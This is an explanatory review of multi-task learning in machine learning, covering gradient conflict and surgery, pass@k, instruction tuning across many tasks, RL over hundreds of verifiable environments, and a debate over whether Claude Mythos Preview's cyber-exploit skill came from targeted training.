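Training on one task can harm another because both change the same weights. For each task, training computes a gradient, a list of how fast the error would rise if each weight increased. It then moves the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) calls two gradients conflicting if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, so that they point partly in opposite directions.

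Suppose a network has two weights, task A has the gradient $g_A=(4,0)$ and task B has $g_B=(-1,1)$. The cosine of the angle between them is about −0.71, so they conflict. Ordinary training adds the gradients to get $(3,1)$. With a step size of 0.01, it changes the weights by $(-0.03,-0.01)$. Multiplying each task's gradient by this change predicts what happens to its error:

$$\text{A: } 4\times(-0.03)=-0.12,\qquad \text{B: } (-1)\times(-0.03)+1\times(-0.01)=+0.02.$$

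Task A improves and task B gets worse. Gradient surgery, the remedy from Yu and colleagues, removes the part of each gradient that opposes the other:

$$g_A'=g_A-\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\lVert g_B\rVert^2}\,g_B=(4,0)+2\,(-1,1)=(2,2),$$

$$g_B'=g_B-\frac{g_A\cdot g_B}{\lVert g_A\rVert^2}\,g_A=(-1,1)+\tfrac14(4,0)=(0,1).$$

The sum is now $(2,3)$. The same step size lowers A's error by 0.08 and B's by 0.01, so both tasks improve.

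The total improvement is slightly smaller, 0.09 instead of 0.10. Yu and colleagues accept that conflict alone does no harm, because adding the gradients is the right way to reduce the total error if the steps are small enough. They think conflict does harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the error curves sharply. Task A's error might then fall by much less than 0.12 while B's rises by more than 0.02. In their experiments on reinforcement learning with many tasks, surgery improved performance by more than 30 percentage points.

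Later work questioned whether such remedies are necessary. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) found that adding up the tasks' errors worked as well as the special methods or better, when combined with standard techniques for keeping training stable and preventing overfitting. The paper suggests that the special methods work partly because they have a similar effect to those techniques. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that gradient surgery works well only if it handles the tasks in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient isn't always right.

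Interference also affects language models. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics and general chat, one after the other. When mathematics came first, the model scored 9.6 points below a chat specialist at chat. When chat came first, it scored only 1.3 points below a mathematics specialist at mathematics, but it lost much of its skill at chat. They found that mathematics training made the model's output less varied, which left it less to explore during chat training.

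When the two subjects were mixed, the model did worse at mathematics than the mathematics specialist, even when 90% of the problems were mathematics. Cai and colleagues then applied gradient surgery separately to each component of the network, because the conflicts were often confined to particular components. Compared with ordinary mixing, this raised average scores across mathematics, chat and instruction following by 4.3 points for one model and 4.5 for another.

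Comparing gradients at a single moment can still miss harm that builds up over several steps. In *One Step, One Lead*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 tests in which a model trained on one domain and then another. The two gradients agreed in nine tests, but in some of those the second update still did substantial damage. The researchers also looked for words that one update made less likely and the next made more likely again, so that the second update partly undid the first. The amount of this reversal correlated with later damage at 0.40, compared with −0.19 for the usual gradient comparison. With only 16 tests, the plausible range for the first figure is 0.05 to 0.69. A training method that discourages such reversals scored 5.7% higher than the component-by-component surgery.

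*To Mix or To Merge* and the Guru experiments found little interference among tasks that nearly all had answers software could check. Cai and colleagues and Lin and colleagues both included open-ended chat, which may reward a very different style of response. If so, the harm from interference depends on which tasks developers combine, and interference is not a general argument against training on many goals.

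### Creating an ability or bringing it out

A large gain after targeted training doesn't prove that the training created the ability. The model may already have had it and used it unreliably, in which case training only brought it out, or elicited it. Researchers often try to distinguish the two with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt,

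$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about a 73% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 60%, the model becomes far more useful, but it could already find the solution. The case that training created a new ability is stronger if the model never succeeded before training, however many attempts it made.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite an earlier finding that reinforcement learning does not improve pass@k, the share of problems solved in at least one of $k$ attempts, when $k$ is large. This suggests that it only elicits abilities the model already has. Their own results were mixed. On competition mathematics, the smaller Guru model beat its untrained version when given few attempts, but the untrained version caught up at 64. The larger model stayed ahead at every number of attempts tested. On the logic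 puzzles, training increased the range of problems that both models could solve.

This matches earlier cases. The model that improved so much after training on one mathematics problem could already do most of the mathematics, while the model that learned to sort robots had failed all 128 attempts before training. However, pass@k can't always show whether a model already had an ability. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that the results also depend on how much randomness the model uses when it writes answers. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of success would also seem to lack the ability in any practical test.

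If pretraining on varied text has already given a model many abilities it doesn't yet show, a little training on a narrow task might elicit several of them at once, including ones it didn't target. Researchers would then credit that training with breadth that came from pretraining.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a test of these ideas at the largest scale. The model was much better than its predecessor at exploiting software flaws. Carlini and colleagues call this skill "a downstream consequence" of general improvements, which they say also made the model better at repairing flaws.

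The size of Claude Mythos Preview's advance depends on the measure. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, report that the model succeeded at 157 of 898 tasks on one benchmark, compared with 15 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks that no model could complete before April 2025. In the institute's simulated 32-step exercise, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It was the first model to finish the exercise, which it did in three of ten attempts. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

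The researcher Beren Millidge thinks Anthropic probably trained the model directly on security tasks, but calls the argument highly speculative and writes, "I have no inside information". The main evidence is that the gains were huge in security, substantial in software engineering and smaller in most other areas. In Millidge's view, a larger pretrained model usually improves modestly at everything, and a spike in one skill usually means developers have built data and training environments for it.

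Security would also be easy to train on. Millidge points out that there is plenty of software to practise on, and that checking whether an attempt succeeded is much easier than succeeding. Anthropic already had training environments for coding and had been testing its models' security skills, so it could have turned those tests into training tasks. Gary Marcus, a critic of claims about general AI, also took the uneven results as a sign of specialisation. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, he called the model "tuned to particular things" and said it was no better at biology than the previous one.

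Uneven gains are weaker evidence than they seem, because general improvement can also produce a large jump on one task. Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time. The AISI exercise shows something like this, since the average number of steps completed rose by about a third while the number of complete runs went from none to three in ten. The model also improved in areas other than security. Its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's official report on the model, describes a "striking leap" on many benchmarks.

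The two accounts may also be closer than they look. When Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it said that a small research team had worked on making the model better at finding and patching flaws, and had "deliberately avoided" improvements that would clearly favour attackers. Anthropic has also advertised for engineers to join a "Cybersecurity RL team" (reinforcement learning) that works on secure coding and fixing vulnerabilities. Neither source shows what Mythos Preview was trained on. But if it was trained on defensive tasks like these, Anthropic could accurately deny training it to exploit flaws, and the skill would be untargeted but would still have come from closely related practice.

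### What would settle the dispute

Anthropic could publish a list of the model's training tasks, including any that involved finding, repairing or exploiting flaws. The list would show whether Millidge is right about direct training, but not how much those tasks contributed or how much the model learned from the large amount of security writing presumably in its pretraining text.

A stronger test would be to train the model again without the suspected tasks, keep everything else the same, and compare the results. If the skill disappeared, the tasks were necessary. If most of it remained, general improvement would be the better explanation, provided the developers had also removed closely related tasks such as repairing flaws. Suppose the old model scored 30% on a security test, the new one scored 90%, and a copy retrained without the suspected tasks scored 80%. Five sixths of the improvement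 would then have occurred without those tasks. Repeating all of the training would be extremely expensive, but most of the disputed practice would come after pretraining, so Anthropic could repeat only the later training.

Another test would compare copies of a model saved at different points in training. Epoch AI reports that an early version of Mythos Preview was about as good at security as GPT-5.5, and that the version released in April was much stronger. Much of the advance therefore seems to have come late, which fits Millidge's emphasis on reinforcement learning after pretraining. But late training could just as easily have improved general coding and persistence as targeted security.

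To find out whether training created the skill or elicited it, researchers would need to give the pretrained model many attempts at the same tasks. Opus 4.6 had managed a few of them, which suggests the ability was not entirely new, but that is a comparison between two different models. Millidge believes that large models have a lot of unused capacity and that reinforcement learning is very good at eliciting it. If so, even direct training on security would have depended on broad pretraining.

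Waiting for other developers to catch up won't do much to show which account is right, because both lead to much the same forecast. Millidge predicted that models with openly available weights could reach similar skill within about a year, given the right training environments. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic expected models this capable to be widely available within 6 to 12 months.

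## Whether more tasks help language models beyond more data

When developers add training tasks, they usually add data as well, so an improvement doesn't prove that the variety of tasks mattered. One way to separate the two effects is to ask more questions about the same examples. This is easiest in supervised training, where every example comes with the right answers.

Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained small neural networks to steer on simulated roads. Some networks received a row of 32 pixels and output only a steering direction. Another version also output eight other features of the same row, such as the position of the road's left edge and the brightness of its surface. It trained on the same images, but its steering error was 15.9% lower than that of the best steering-only network. With real camera images of doors, extra labels reduced the error in locating doorknobs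 by 23.5%.

The extra labels can even come from information the network won't have in use. Caruana had records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, including 35 laboratory results that hospitals usually obtain only after admission. A network that helps doctors decide whom to admit can't take these results as inputs. But when it learned to predict them during training, it made fewer errors identifying low-risk patients at all five thresholds, though the differences at two of them could be due to chance.

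Labels are also data, so these experiments don't completely isolate the effect of variety. However, Caruana ran a further test that ruled out the possibility that adding outputs helps regardless of what they contain. The improvement came from the information in the related tasks.

### Features that serve several labels

In Caruana's multitask network, all the outputs use the same hidden layer, a set of numbers that the network computes from the image. A simplified version of the steering problem shows why this helps. A road with its left edge at pixel 10 and its right edge at pixel 22 has its centre at pixel 16. A network trained only to find the centre can keep that one number and discard the rest. A wider road from 6 to 26 has the same centre, so the network may treat the two roads as identical.

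If the network must also report the width, it has to keep a second number, which is 12 for the first road and 20 for the second. The centre $c$ and the width $w$ together determine the road's edges, which the network never trained on. The left edge is $c-w/2$, which is 10 for the first road and 6 for the second, and the right edge is $c+w/2$, which is 22 and 26. To learn to report the edges, the network needs new weights in its output layer but no new features.

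A hundred extra labels that depended only on the centre would not have had this effect, because the network could still discard the width. Once the network represents both the centre and the width, more labels about the edges may make those two numbers more accurate but won't add a third. The benefit depends on how much the labels differ, as it does with goals in reinforcement learning.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general version of this idea. Its multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer internal representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possible solutions. Johnston and Fusi (2023) found some support for this kind of sharing across tasks. When they trained networks on many yes-or-no classifications of the same inputs, the networks came to represent the underlying variables in a form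 that new classifications could reuse.

But a network doesn't necessarily use what it learns from one task for the others. Caruana notes that some parts of a hidden layer may specialise in one task while the outputs for other tasks don't use them. A large enough network might therefore learn many tasks separately and gain little that helps with new ones.

### One objective or many tasks in disguise

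The question is more complicated for language models because developers can train them on many tasks without listing any. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, describe a general system as one that estimates $p(\text{output}\mid\text{input},\text{task})$. Ordinary text can supply the task, the input and the output. For example, a web page that quotes a French sentence and then explains it in English contains an example of translation. They found many such examples in the eight million web pages used to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

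Pretraining minimises the average loss over all $T$ words in the text,

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the word at position $t$. A developer who wanted only a translator could use the same formula but add up only the terms for translated words. Radford and colleagues conclude that a model with the lowest possible loss on all words would also have the lowest possible loss on translation.

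Real models don't reach this minimum. Suppose one word in 10,000 belongs to a translation, and a model's loss on each of those words is 3 units higher than it needs to be. Its average loss is only 0.0003 higher as a result, so a model can predict text very well on average and still translate badly. In preliminary experiments, Radford and colleagues found that large enough models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit training. GPT-2 answered questions about a passage at least as well as three of four earlier systems, without using the test's 127,000-plus training examples.

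The developers specified only one objective, predicting the next word, and people who think one demanding objective is enough can cite this as evidence. Those who favour many goals can reply that the text contained thousands of tasks and that prediction was just their common format. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, note that some websites list trivia questions with answers, the same material a developer would use to train a model to answer trivia questions. They suspect that examples like these explain much of what models can do without further training, which would support the view that models gain mainly what they practised.

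The first two readings describe the same training, so GPT-2's success doesn't show which is right. They would differ for a model trained on an equally large body of narrow text, such as only weather reports. Hardly anyone would expect that model to become generally competent, so the objective alone is not enough. But Silver and colleagues, who argued for a single objective, always assumed a rich environment, and varied text could count as one.

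Radford and colleagues also suggested that explicit training might need hundreds or thousands of tasks to produce a system that handles new tasks well. Learning systems typically need that many examples to handle new examples well, and the same may be true of tasks if each one counts as a single example of what a task can be. The two most ambitious projects at the time had used 10 and 17 tasks, and Radford and colleagues doubted that people could create enough by hand.

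### From 62 datasets to 1,800 tasks

Within a few years, researchers had collected that many tasks. Webson and colleagues and Wei, Bosma and colleagues (*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, 2021) each rewrote 62 public datasets as instructions with answers. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (*Super-NaturalInstructions*, 2022) recruited 88 contributors to describe 1,616 tasks. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (*The Flan Collection*, 2023) merged most of the earlier collections into one. These groups all tuned models on the tasks after pretraining. Aribandi, Tay and colleagues (*ExT5*, 2021) instead mixed 107 labelled tasks into pretraining, while keeping the total amount of text the same.

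| Source | Training tasks | Held-out test | Effect of more tasks | Where the gain levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 1 to 7 groups of datasets | 3 other groups | Average score rose with every group except sentiment analysis | Not within 7 groups |
| Webson and colleagues | 39, 49 and 55 datasets | 5 datasets | Median score rose on all 5 at both steps | Not within 55 datasets |
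| Aribandi and colleagues | 0 or 107 tasks | Science questions, translation, finding names | Smallest model gained 9.9 points on science questions and under 1 point on the others | Not measured on these tests |
| Wang and colleagues | Up to 757 tasks | 119 tasks | Score rose by a similar amount with each doubling | Not within 757 tasks |
| Longpre and colleagues | 8 to 1,836 tasks | MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | Score rose by a similar amount with each doubling | Only in the smallest of 5 models |

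In one strict test of whether a model could tell if one sentence follows from another, Wei and colleagues removed every dataset of that kind from training, along with datasets about paraphrasing. Their model beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples. Webson and colleagues' model, about one sixteenth the size of GPT-3, matched or beat it on 9 of 11 held-out datasets.

Wang and colleagues measured how closely a model's answers overlapped with correct ones. On the 119 unseen tasks, a model with 11 billion parameters scored 30.2 before tuning and 62.0 afterwards. A model trained directly on those tasks scored 74.3, so tuning on many other tasks closed about 72% of the gap.

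A steady gain per doubling means each new task adds less than the one before. Going from 900 tasks to 1,800 helps about as much as going from 8 to 16. Adding tasks can also hurt performance on the tasks a developer cares about most. Longpre and colleagues included the same eight tasks in every run. Scores on those eight peaked at about 200 tasks and then fell, while MMLU scores kept rising. Interference between tasks may have caused the drop, or the eight tasks may have made up a shrinking share of the training. Larger models' scores peaked at higher task counts and fell less.

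### More tasks from the same examples

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of examples per task, which gives the clearest comparison between adding tasks and adding data. Performance on unseen tasks stopped improving at 64 examples per task, although the tasks had about 3,100 on average. But as the number of tasks increased, performance was still improving at 757. Extra tasks could also make up for a smaller model. A model trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, while one about four times as large scored 48.4 after training on 128 tasks.

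Developers can also make new tasks by reversing old examples, such as by training a model to write a question that fits a given answer. When Longpre and colleagues left out these reversed tasks, their model's MMLU score fell from 50.3% to 41.7%, but its score on the eight tasks it had trained on stayed at 73.8%. The reversed tasks helped even though they added no new facts, much as the additional tasks did in Caruana's work with roads.

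Webson and colleagues found the same with 11 held-out datasets. Adding prompts that changed the task, including reversed ones, raised the median score on nine of them. Extra wordings of the original tasks also helped on eight, whereas Wei and colleagues had found that they made hardly any difference. Webson and colleagues suggest that their own wordings helped more because they were more varied.

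A model trained on more tasks can still perform worse. Longpre and colleagues trained copies of the same model on different collections of tasks. The copy trained on more than 1,500 tasks from Wang and colleagues scored 35.6% on MMLU, while the copy trained on 62 datasets from Wei and colleagues scored 41.4%. Tasks in the larger collection are often much narrower, and the collections also phrase instructions differently. Longpre and colleagues caution against expecting further gains beyond 1,800 tasks without attention to the tasks' diversity and quality.

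Choosing the right tasks in advance is difficult too. Aribandi and colleagues trained models on pairs of task families to measure which families helped others, then assembled a set of 48 tasks from the best families. Pretraining on this set raised the score on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests, only from 76.1 to 76.4. Random sets of 55 tasks averaged 77.0, and all 107 tasks gave 79.9. However, the full collection included SuperGLUE's own tasks, and a random set of 55 would have included only some of them. Part of the apparent benefit of using more tasks may therefore have come from training on the tested tasks themselves.

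### What the extra tasks teach

Sixty-four examples may be enough to show a model what kind of request it is dealing with, though they seem too few to teach it a subject. If so, the extra tasks mainly help the model use what it learned in pretraining. Several results support this. When Wei and colleagues trained copies of their model on the same datasets without instructions, the copies did much worse on held-out tasks. Tuning also helped little with tests that ask a model to complete a sentence or paragraph, which it had already learned to do in pretraining. It improved scores on only three of seven tests of common sense and of what words refer to.

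On one sentence-completion test, the model from Webson and colleagues scored 33.7% with instructions in the prompt and 57.9% without them. A 24-point change from wording alone suggests that some of the gains on held-out tasks may also come from a better match between the question and the way the model has learned to answer. Labelled tasks also couldn't replace ordinary text. A model that Aribandi and colleagues pretrained on the 107 tasks alone did far worse than models that also learned from web pages.

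The effect of model size is less clear. Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved performance on unseen tasks in models with 68 billion parameters or more, but reduced it in models with 8 billion or fewer. They suggest that small models use up their capacity on the training tasks. The size needed can't be the same for all models, because Webson and colleagues saw improvements in a 3-billion-parameter model with a different design and kind of pretraining.

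In the experiments by Aribandi and colleagues, the benefit of extra training tasks on SuperGLUE shrank as models grew, from 3.8 points in the smallest model to 0.4 in the largest. The larger models had less room to improve, but that explains only part of the decline, since the extra tasks removed about 16% of the smallest model's shortfall from a perfect score and only 4% of the largest model's. The researchers also trained every model in this comparison directly on each test task before scoring it. Other tasks seem to add little for a large model that gets such practice, but they matter more when a model has to do a task without it.

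These models were small and lightly trained by today's standards, and newer reinforcement learning results only partly agree with the earlier findings. Training on one mathematics problem improved a model's scores as much as training on 1,209 problems, which fits the idea that later training mostly brings out what the model learned in pretraining. But training on the six domains of the Guru collection helped mainly in those domains, so the steady gains seen in 2022 from adding written tasks may not carry over to every kind of training.

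### Clicking, dragging and drawing

In *Covering Human Action Space for Computer Use*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of varied training data on models that operate a computer. They trained a four-billion-parameter model to turn a written instruction and a screenshot into clicks, drags or drawn lines. They started with two million examples of buttons, menus and similar controls, then added other kinds of content one at a time. The table shows the model's success rate on each kind, in percent.

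| Training data | Examples (millions) | Controls | Text | Tables | Drawings | Photographs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 2 | 31.6 | 6.3 | 21.9 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| + text | 3 | 34.2 | 31.3 | 28.1 | 9.4 | 4.8 | 21.5 |
| + tables | 4 | 23.7 | 28.1 | 40.6 | 10.9 | 9.5 | 22.5 |
| + drawings | 5 | 28.9 | 25.0 | 46.9 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 28.5 |
| + photographs | 6 | 26.3 | 28.1 | 50.0 | 29.7 | 23.8 | 31.6 |
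| + examples labelled by people | 6.5 | 34.2 | 31.3 | 56.3 | 37.5 | 26.2 | 37.1 |

Adding one kind of content often improved performance on other kinds. When the researchers added drawings, for example, the success rate on photographs rose from 9.5% to 16.7%, before the model had trained on any photographs. But of the 16.8-point rise in the average from the first row to the fifth, about 70% came from better performance on whichever kind of content the researchers had just added, and about 30% from changes in performance on the other kinds.

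The benchmark has only 206 items, so the improvement on photographs is about three more correct answers. Scores also varied by around 3 points between neighbouring checkpoints of the same training run, and performance on controls fell by more than 10 points when tables were the new content. The amount of data also more than tripled, so Zhang and colleagues increased each kind of data separately and found that the improvements did not continue. They conclude that the variety of tasks may matter at least as much as the amount of data.

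Zhang and colleagues also divided the benchmark into 33 narrow tasks, such as selecting a single word or dragging the edge of a column. Their computer-generated training data covered 20 of these, but the model succeeded at least once on 27. They call this "limited compositional generalization" and suggest that a model that has learned to handle text and images separately may be able to select text inside an image. But with about six items per task, one success is weak evidence that the model can do a task. The count of 20 also leaves out the examples labelled by people, which may have included some of the other tasks.

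Further training on clicks alone, in common software, raised the model's scores on two click-based benchmarks by about 14 and 15 points, but its average on the broader benchmark fell from 44.4% to 36.5%. Zhang and colleagues also warn that learning to click on filled table cells does not teach a model to click on empty ones. If transfer can fail between tasks that people would consider almost identical, developers can't rely on a varied training set to teach every skill it leaves out.

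## Reinforcement learning across hundreds of environments

Instruction tuning on more kinds of tasks improved language models' performance on unseen tasks, even after extra examples of each task had stopped helping. Reinforcement learning allows a stricter comparison because a program can generate endless problems of one kind. Researchers can therefore test whether training on one task is as useful as spreading the same amount of training over hundreds.

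### A program that sets and marks problems

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) introduces 400 verifiable environments built by hand. In the sorting environment, for example, the model has to sort a list of numbers in ascending order. A difficulty level $d$ sets the length of the list at roughly $3\times1.1^d$, which is 3 numbers at level 0, 8 at level 10 and 20 at level 20.

The model can't run code, so it has to sort the list by reasoning in text. The checker sorts the same list with an ordinary program and counts how many of the $N$ numbers the model put in the right place. If $x$ are right, the reward is

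$$R=\left(\frac{x}{N}\right)^{10}.$$

A perfect answer earns 1, while a list of ten numbers with two swapped earns $0.8^{10}$, or about 0.11. An answer the checker can't parse earns −1. Some environments don't need a program that can solve the problem. In one, the generator creates a function and differentiates it, and the model must recover the original. The checker only has to differentiate the model's answer.

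The difficulty adapts to the model. Training starts at level 0, and the system counts correct answers at the highest level reached. After at least 128 attempts at that level, it adds a harder level if the model got 90% or more right. Otherwise it restarts the count. It draws problems only from the four highest levels reached, so easy ones drop out as the model improves.

A model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts earn the same reward. When Zeng and colleagues trained a model to sort lists from only the two easiest levels, it soon sorted all of them correctly and stopped learning. When they drew lists from levels 0 to 100, most were too hard and the model learned slowly. No single range would suit hundreds of environments either. After 400 steps of training on 256 environments, the highest level that models had reached ranged from 0 to 12, depending on the environment.

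### The same amount of practice, spread more widely

Zeng and colleagues set aside 50 environments for testing and trained four models on sets of 1, 4, 16 and 256 other environments. Each set contained all the smaller ones. The single environment was multiplication, the set of four added division, sorting and a number game, and the set of 16 added problems such as finding the shortest path through a network. One model was a general model with 7 billion parameters. The other three had 1.5 billion parameters each and had already received different amounts of training in reasoning.

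For every model, each larger set of training environments led to higher accuracy on 2,500 problems from the held-out environments. The training set-up was otherwise identical, so models trained on 256 environments had far less practice at each one. The multiplication environment could supply unlimited problems of increasing difficulty, so a shortage of data doesn't explain why training on it led to the lowest accuracy.

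This result counts against the view that one demanding objective is enough, although Silver and colleagues had in mind a much richer environment than multiplying ever longer numbers. The comparison also used only one series of nested sets, so a different single environment might have done better than multiplication.

In *InternBootcamp*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with 704 tasks, most of which a language model helped program. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on random sets of 8, 32, 128 and 512 tasks, with 128 problems per step for up to 500 steps. If the tasks came up equally often, a full run would include 8,000 problems per task with the smallest set and 125 with the largest. Performance on a benchmark of 118 tasks still rose steadily with the number of training tasks.

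Li and colleagues averaged the 8-task results over four different selections of tasks, so one unlucky choice can't explain them. However, they had to stop those runs at step 300 because the model was getting nearly every problem either right on all its attempts or wrong on all of them, which left almost nothing to learn from. Larger sets may therefore do better partly because they take longer to run out of useful problems. Adapting the difficulty to the model, as RLVE does, might have kept the smaller sets useful for longer.

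A test with computer programs gives clearer evidence that variety helps across subjects. Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data and Curricula*, had a language model write problems for four environments:

- In induction, the model writes a program that matches examples of inputs and outputs.
- In deduction, it predicts what a given program will output.
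- In abduction, it finds an input that produces a given output.
- In fuzzing, it finds an input that makes a program fail a test.

One copy of an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 20,000 induction problems, and another on 5,000 problems from each environment. The second copy did better on two mathematics benchmarks, although neither copy had trained on mathematics. On programming tests, it was slightly less likely to succeed on the first attempt but more likely to succeed at least once in ten attempts. With the total number of problems fixed, variety helped most with mathematics, the subject furthest from the training.

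### New worlds as well as new tasks

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between adding tasks and building worlds with new rules. By their definitions, most of RLVE's 400 environments are closer to new tasks, because the model always reads a problem and writes an answer. Software applications are closer to new worlds, because each has its own controls and responds to them in its own way.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, a project involving Alibaba's Qwen team, built imitations of 94 web applications for training models to use computers. Testing the number of environments with reinforcement learning would have cost too much, so they trained a model to imitate successful recordings of a stronger one. They compared three training sets:

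| Applications | Recordings per application | Total recordings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 80 | about 38 | 3,000 |
| 80 | 75 | 6,000 |

Going from 10 applications to 80 with the same number of recordings modestly improved results on a separate test of computer use. Doubling the recordings from the 80 applications improved them substantially more. Wang and colleagues conclude that more recordings can't replace variety, but they did not test 6,000 recordings from 10 applications, so the extra recordings might have helped just as much in the narrower set.

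Gains from new environments may also shrink as a collection grows. In *EnvFactory*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to use simulated tools for tasks such as shopping and travel. Models of three sizes improved as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85, but the first increase helped more. Xu and colleagues call this diminishing returns and suggest that later environments may overlap with earlier ones.

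The evidence for that is weak, because the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10. Even if every environment had helped equally, the first gain would have been 2.5 times the second. The larger sets probably also contained more training examples, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more data.

The number of environments is a poor way to compare projects. EnvFactory's 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 85 environments, scored 48.5% on conversations that require several rounds of tool use. Models of the same size that other teams trained on 191 and 526 environments scored 45.0% and 40.8%. At 8 billion parameters, however, the model trained on 191 environments scored 51.9%, compared with 49.0% for EnvFactory's. The projects also differed in the quality of their environments and in their training methods.

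### How similar the tests were to the training

RLVE kept its test environments out of training, but many seem to have close relatives there. To judge by their names, these include:

| Held-out environment | Training environment |
|---|---|
| SubsetSumSequence | SubsetSum |
| CountdownClose | CountdownEqual |
| SkyscraperPuzzle | SkyscraperSumPuzzle |
| DoubleStackSorting | SingleStackSorting |

All four of these training environments are in the set of 256, and none is in the set of 16. Suppose each held-out environment had one useful relative among the 350 others. A random set of 16 would include that relative about 5% of the time, and a random set of 256 about 73%. Accuracy could then rise with the number of environments even if the model learned only from close relatives. Comparing held-out environments that have close relatives in training with those that don't would help show how much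 of the rise comes from those relatives.

The problem is worse in InternBootcamp. Li and colleagues removed individual training problems that matched the benchmark, but they acknowledge that the task categories might overlap. If all 118 test tasks were in the pool of 704, a random choice of 512 would include about 86 of them, and a random choice of 8 only one or two. The steady rise in scores could then come largely from practising more of the tested tasks.

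Other benchmarks give some idea of how far the training carried over. Li and colleagues trained three 32-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning on their full collection of more than 1,000 tasks. The table shows their scores before and after training, in percent.

| Starting model | InternBootcamp's own benchmark | Average of nine other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.4 → 46.9 | 42.3 → 43.0 |
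| The same model after imitating worked solutions | 61.1 → 59.5 | 53.2 → 61.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.5 → 55.7 | 52.5 → 56.9 |

The first model nearly doubled its score on the project's own benchmark but hardly improved elsewhere, which fits the view that models mainly get better at what they practise. The other two had already learned to write long solutions, and both improved on the outside tests. Broad reinforcement learning may therefore transfer further when a model already has reasoning habits that it can apply to new problems.

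The second model's 8.6-point gain on outside tests is less impressive than it looks. Over two fifths of it came from one science benchmark, where imitation training had lowered the score from 44.7% to 26.2% before reinforcement learning raised it to 60.7%. Two of the nine outside benchmarks had also supplied some of the training tasks.

Breadth probably has some effect of its own, because the programming experiment improved mathematics without adding any problems. But in the experiments with hundreds of environments, nobody has shown how much of the gain would remain without training tasks that closely resemble the test tasks.

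### Fresh problems at the right difficulty

In RLVE, Zeng and colleagues also took ProRL-1.5B-v2, a model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one processor) of reinforcement learning, and trained it on all 400 environments for about 1,100 more GPU-hours. Its average score on six benchmarks of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. Another team had continued the original training for 3,600 GPU-hours, which raised the average by 0.49 points.

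The original collection was already varied, with about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, logic, science and following instructions, so this does not compare broad training with narrow training. The model had practised those problems until it was learning little from them, whereas the new environments kept supplying problems that it hadn't seen and could only sometimes solve. Fresh problems at a suitable difficulty could explain much of the gap. The two runs also came from different teams and used different training set-ups.

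In a second comparison, Zeng and colleagues trained copies of OpenThinker3-1.5B on either the 400 environments or about 103,000 mathematics problems, using the same method and number of steps. The model had not previously been trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. Training on the environments gave an average score about 2 points higher on the same six benchmarks. Scores were higher on programming, logic and most of the mathematics tests, and about the same on a mathematics competition.

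The copy trained on mathematics was not clearly ahead in that subject, which suggests that models gain more than what they practise. But the environments also cover algebra, calculus and number theory, and their difficulty adapted to the model, while the mathematics collection's did not. To isolate the effect of difficulty, Zeng and colleagues trained four models on the same 256 environments with levels drawn from a fixed range of 0 to 20. All four did worse than with adaptive difficulty, although the fixed range included every level the adaptive runs had reached.

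Adding new problems doesn't always help either. When Sancaktar and colleagues increased the number of real programming problems from 25,000 to 81,000, performance still levelled off early. They also trained a Llama model on 20,000 synthetic problems spread across the four environments. It did better in mathematics than a copy trained on 25,000 real programming problems, and was more likely to solve a programming problem at least once in ten attempts. This suggests that variety can make up for having fewer problems, but the synthetic problems may also have differed from the real ones in difficulty and style.

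Sancaktar and colleagues then trained models on 3,036 problems of a single difficulty. Easy problems brought quick gains that didn't carry over well to harder tests, and models learned slowly from hard problems because they rarely solved them. Medium problems gave the best balance. A larger collection of environments could therefore help simply because it is more likely to include problems of useful difficulty.

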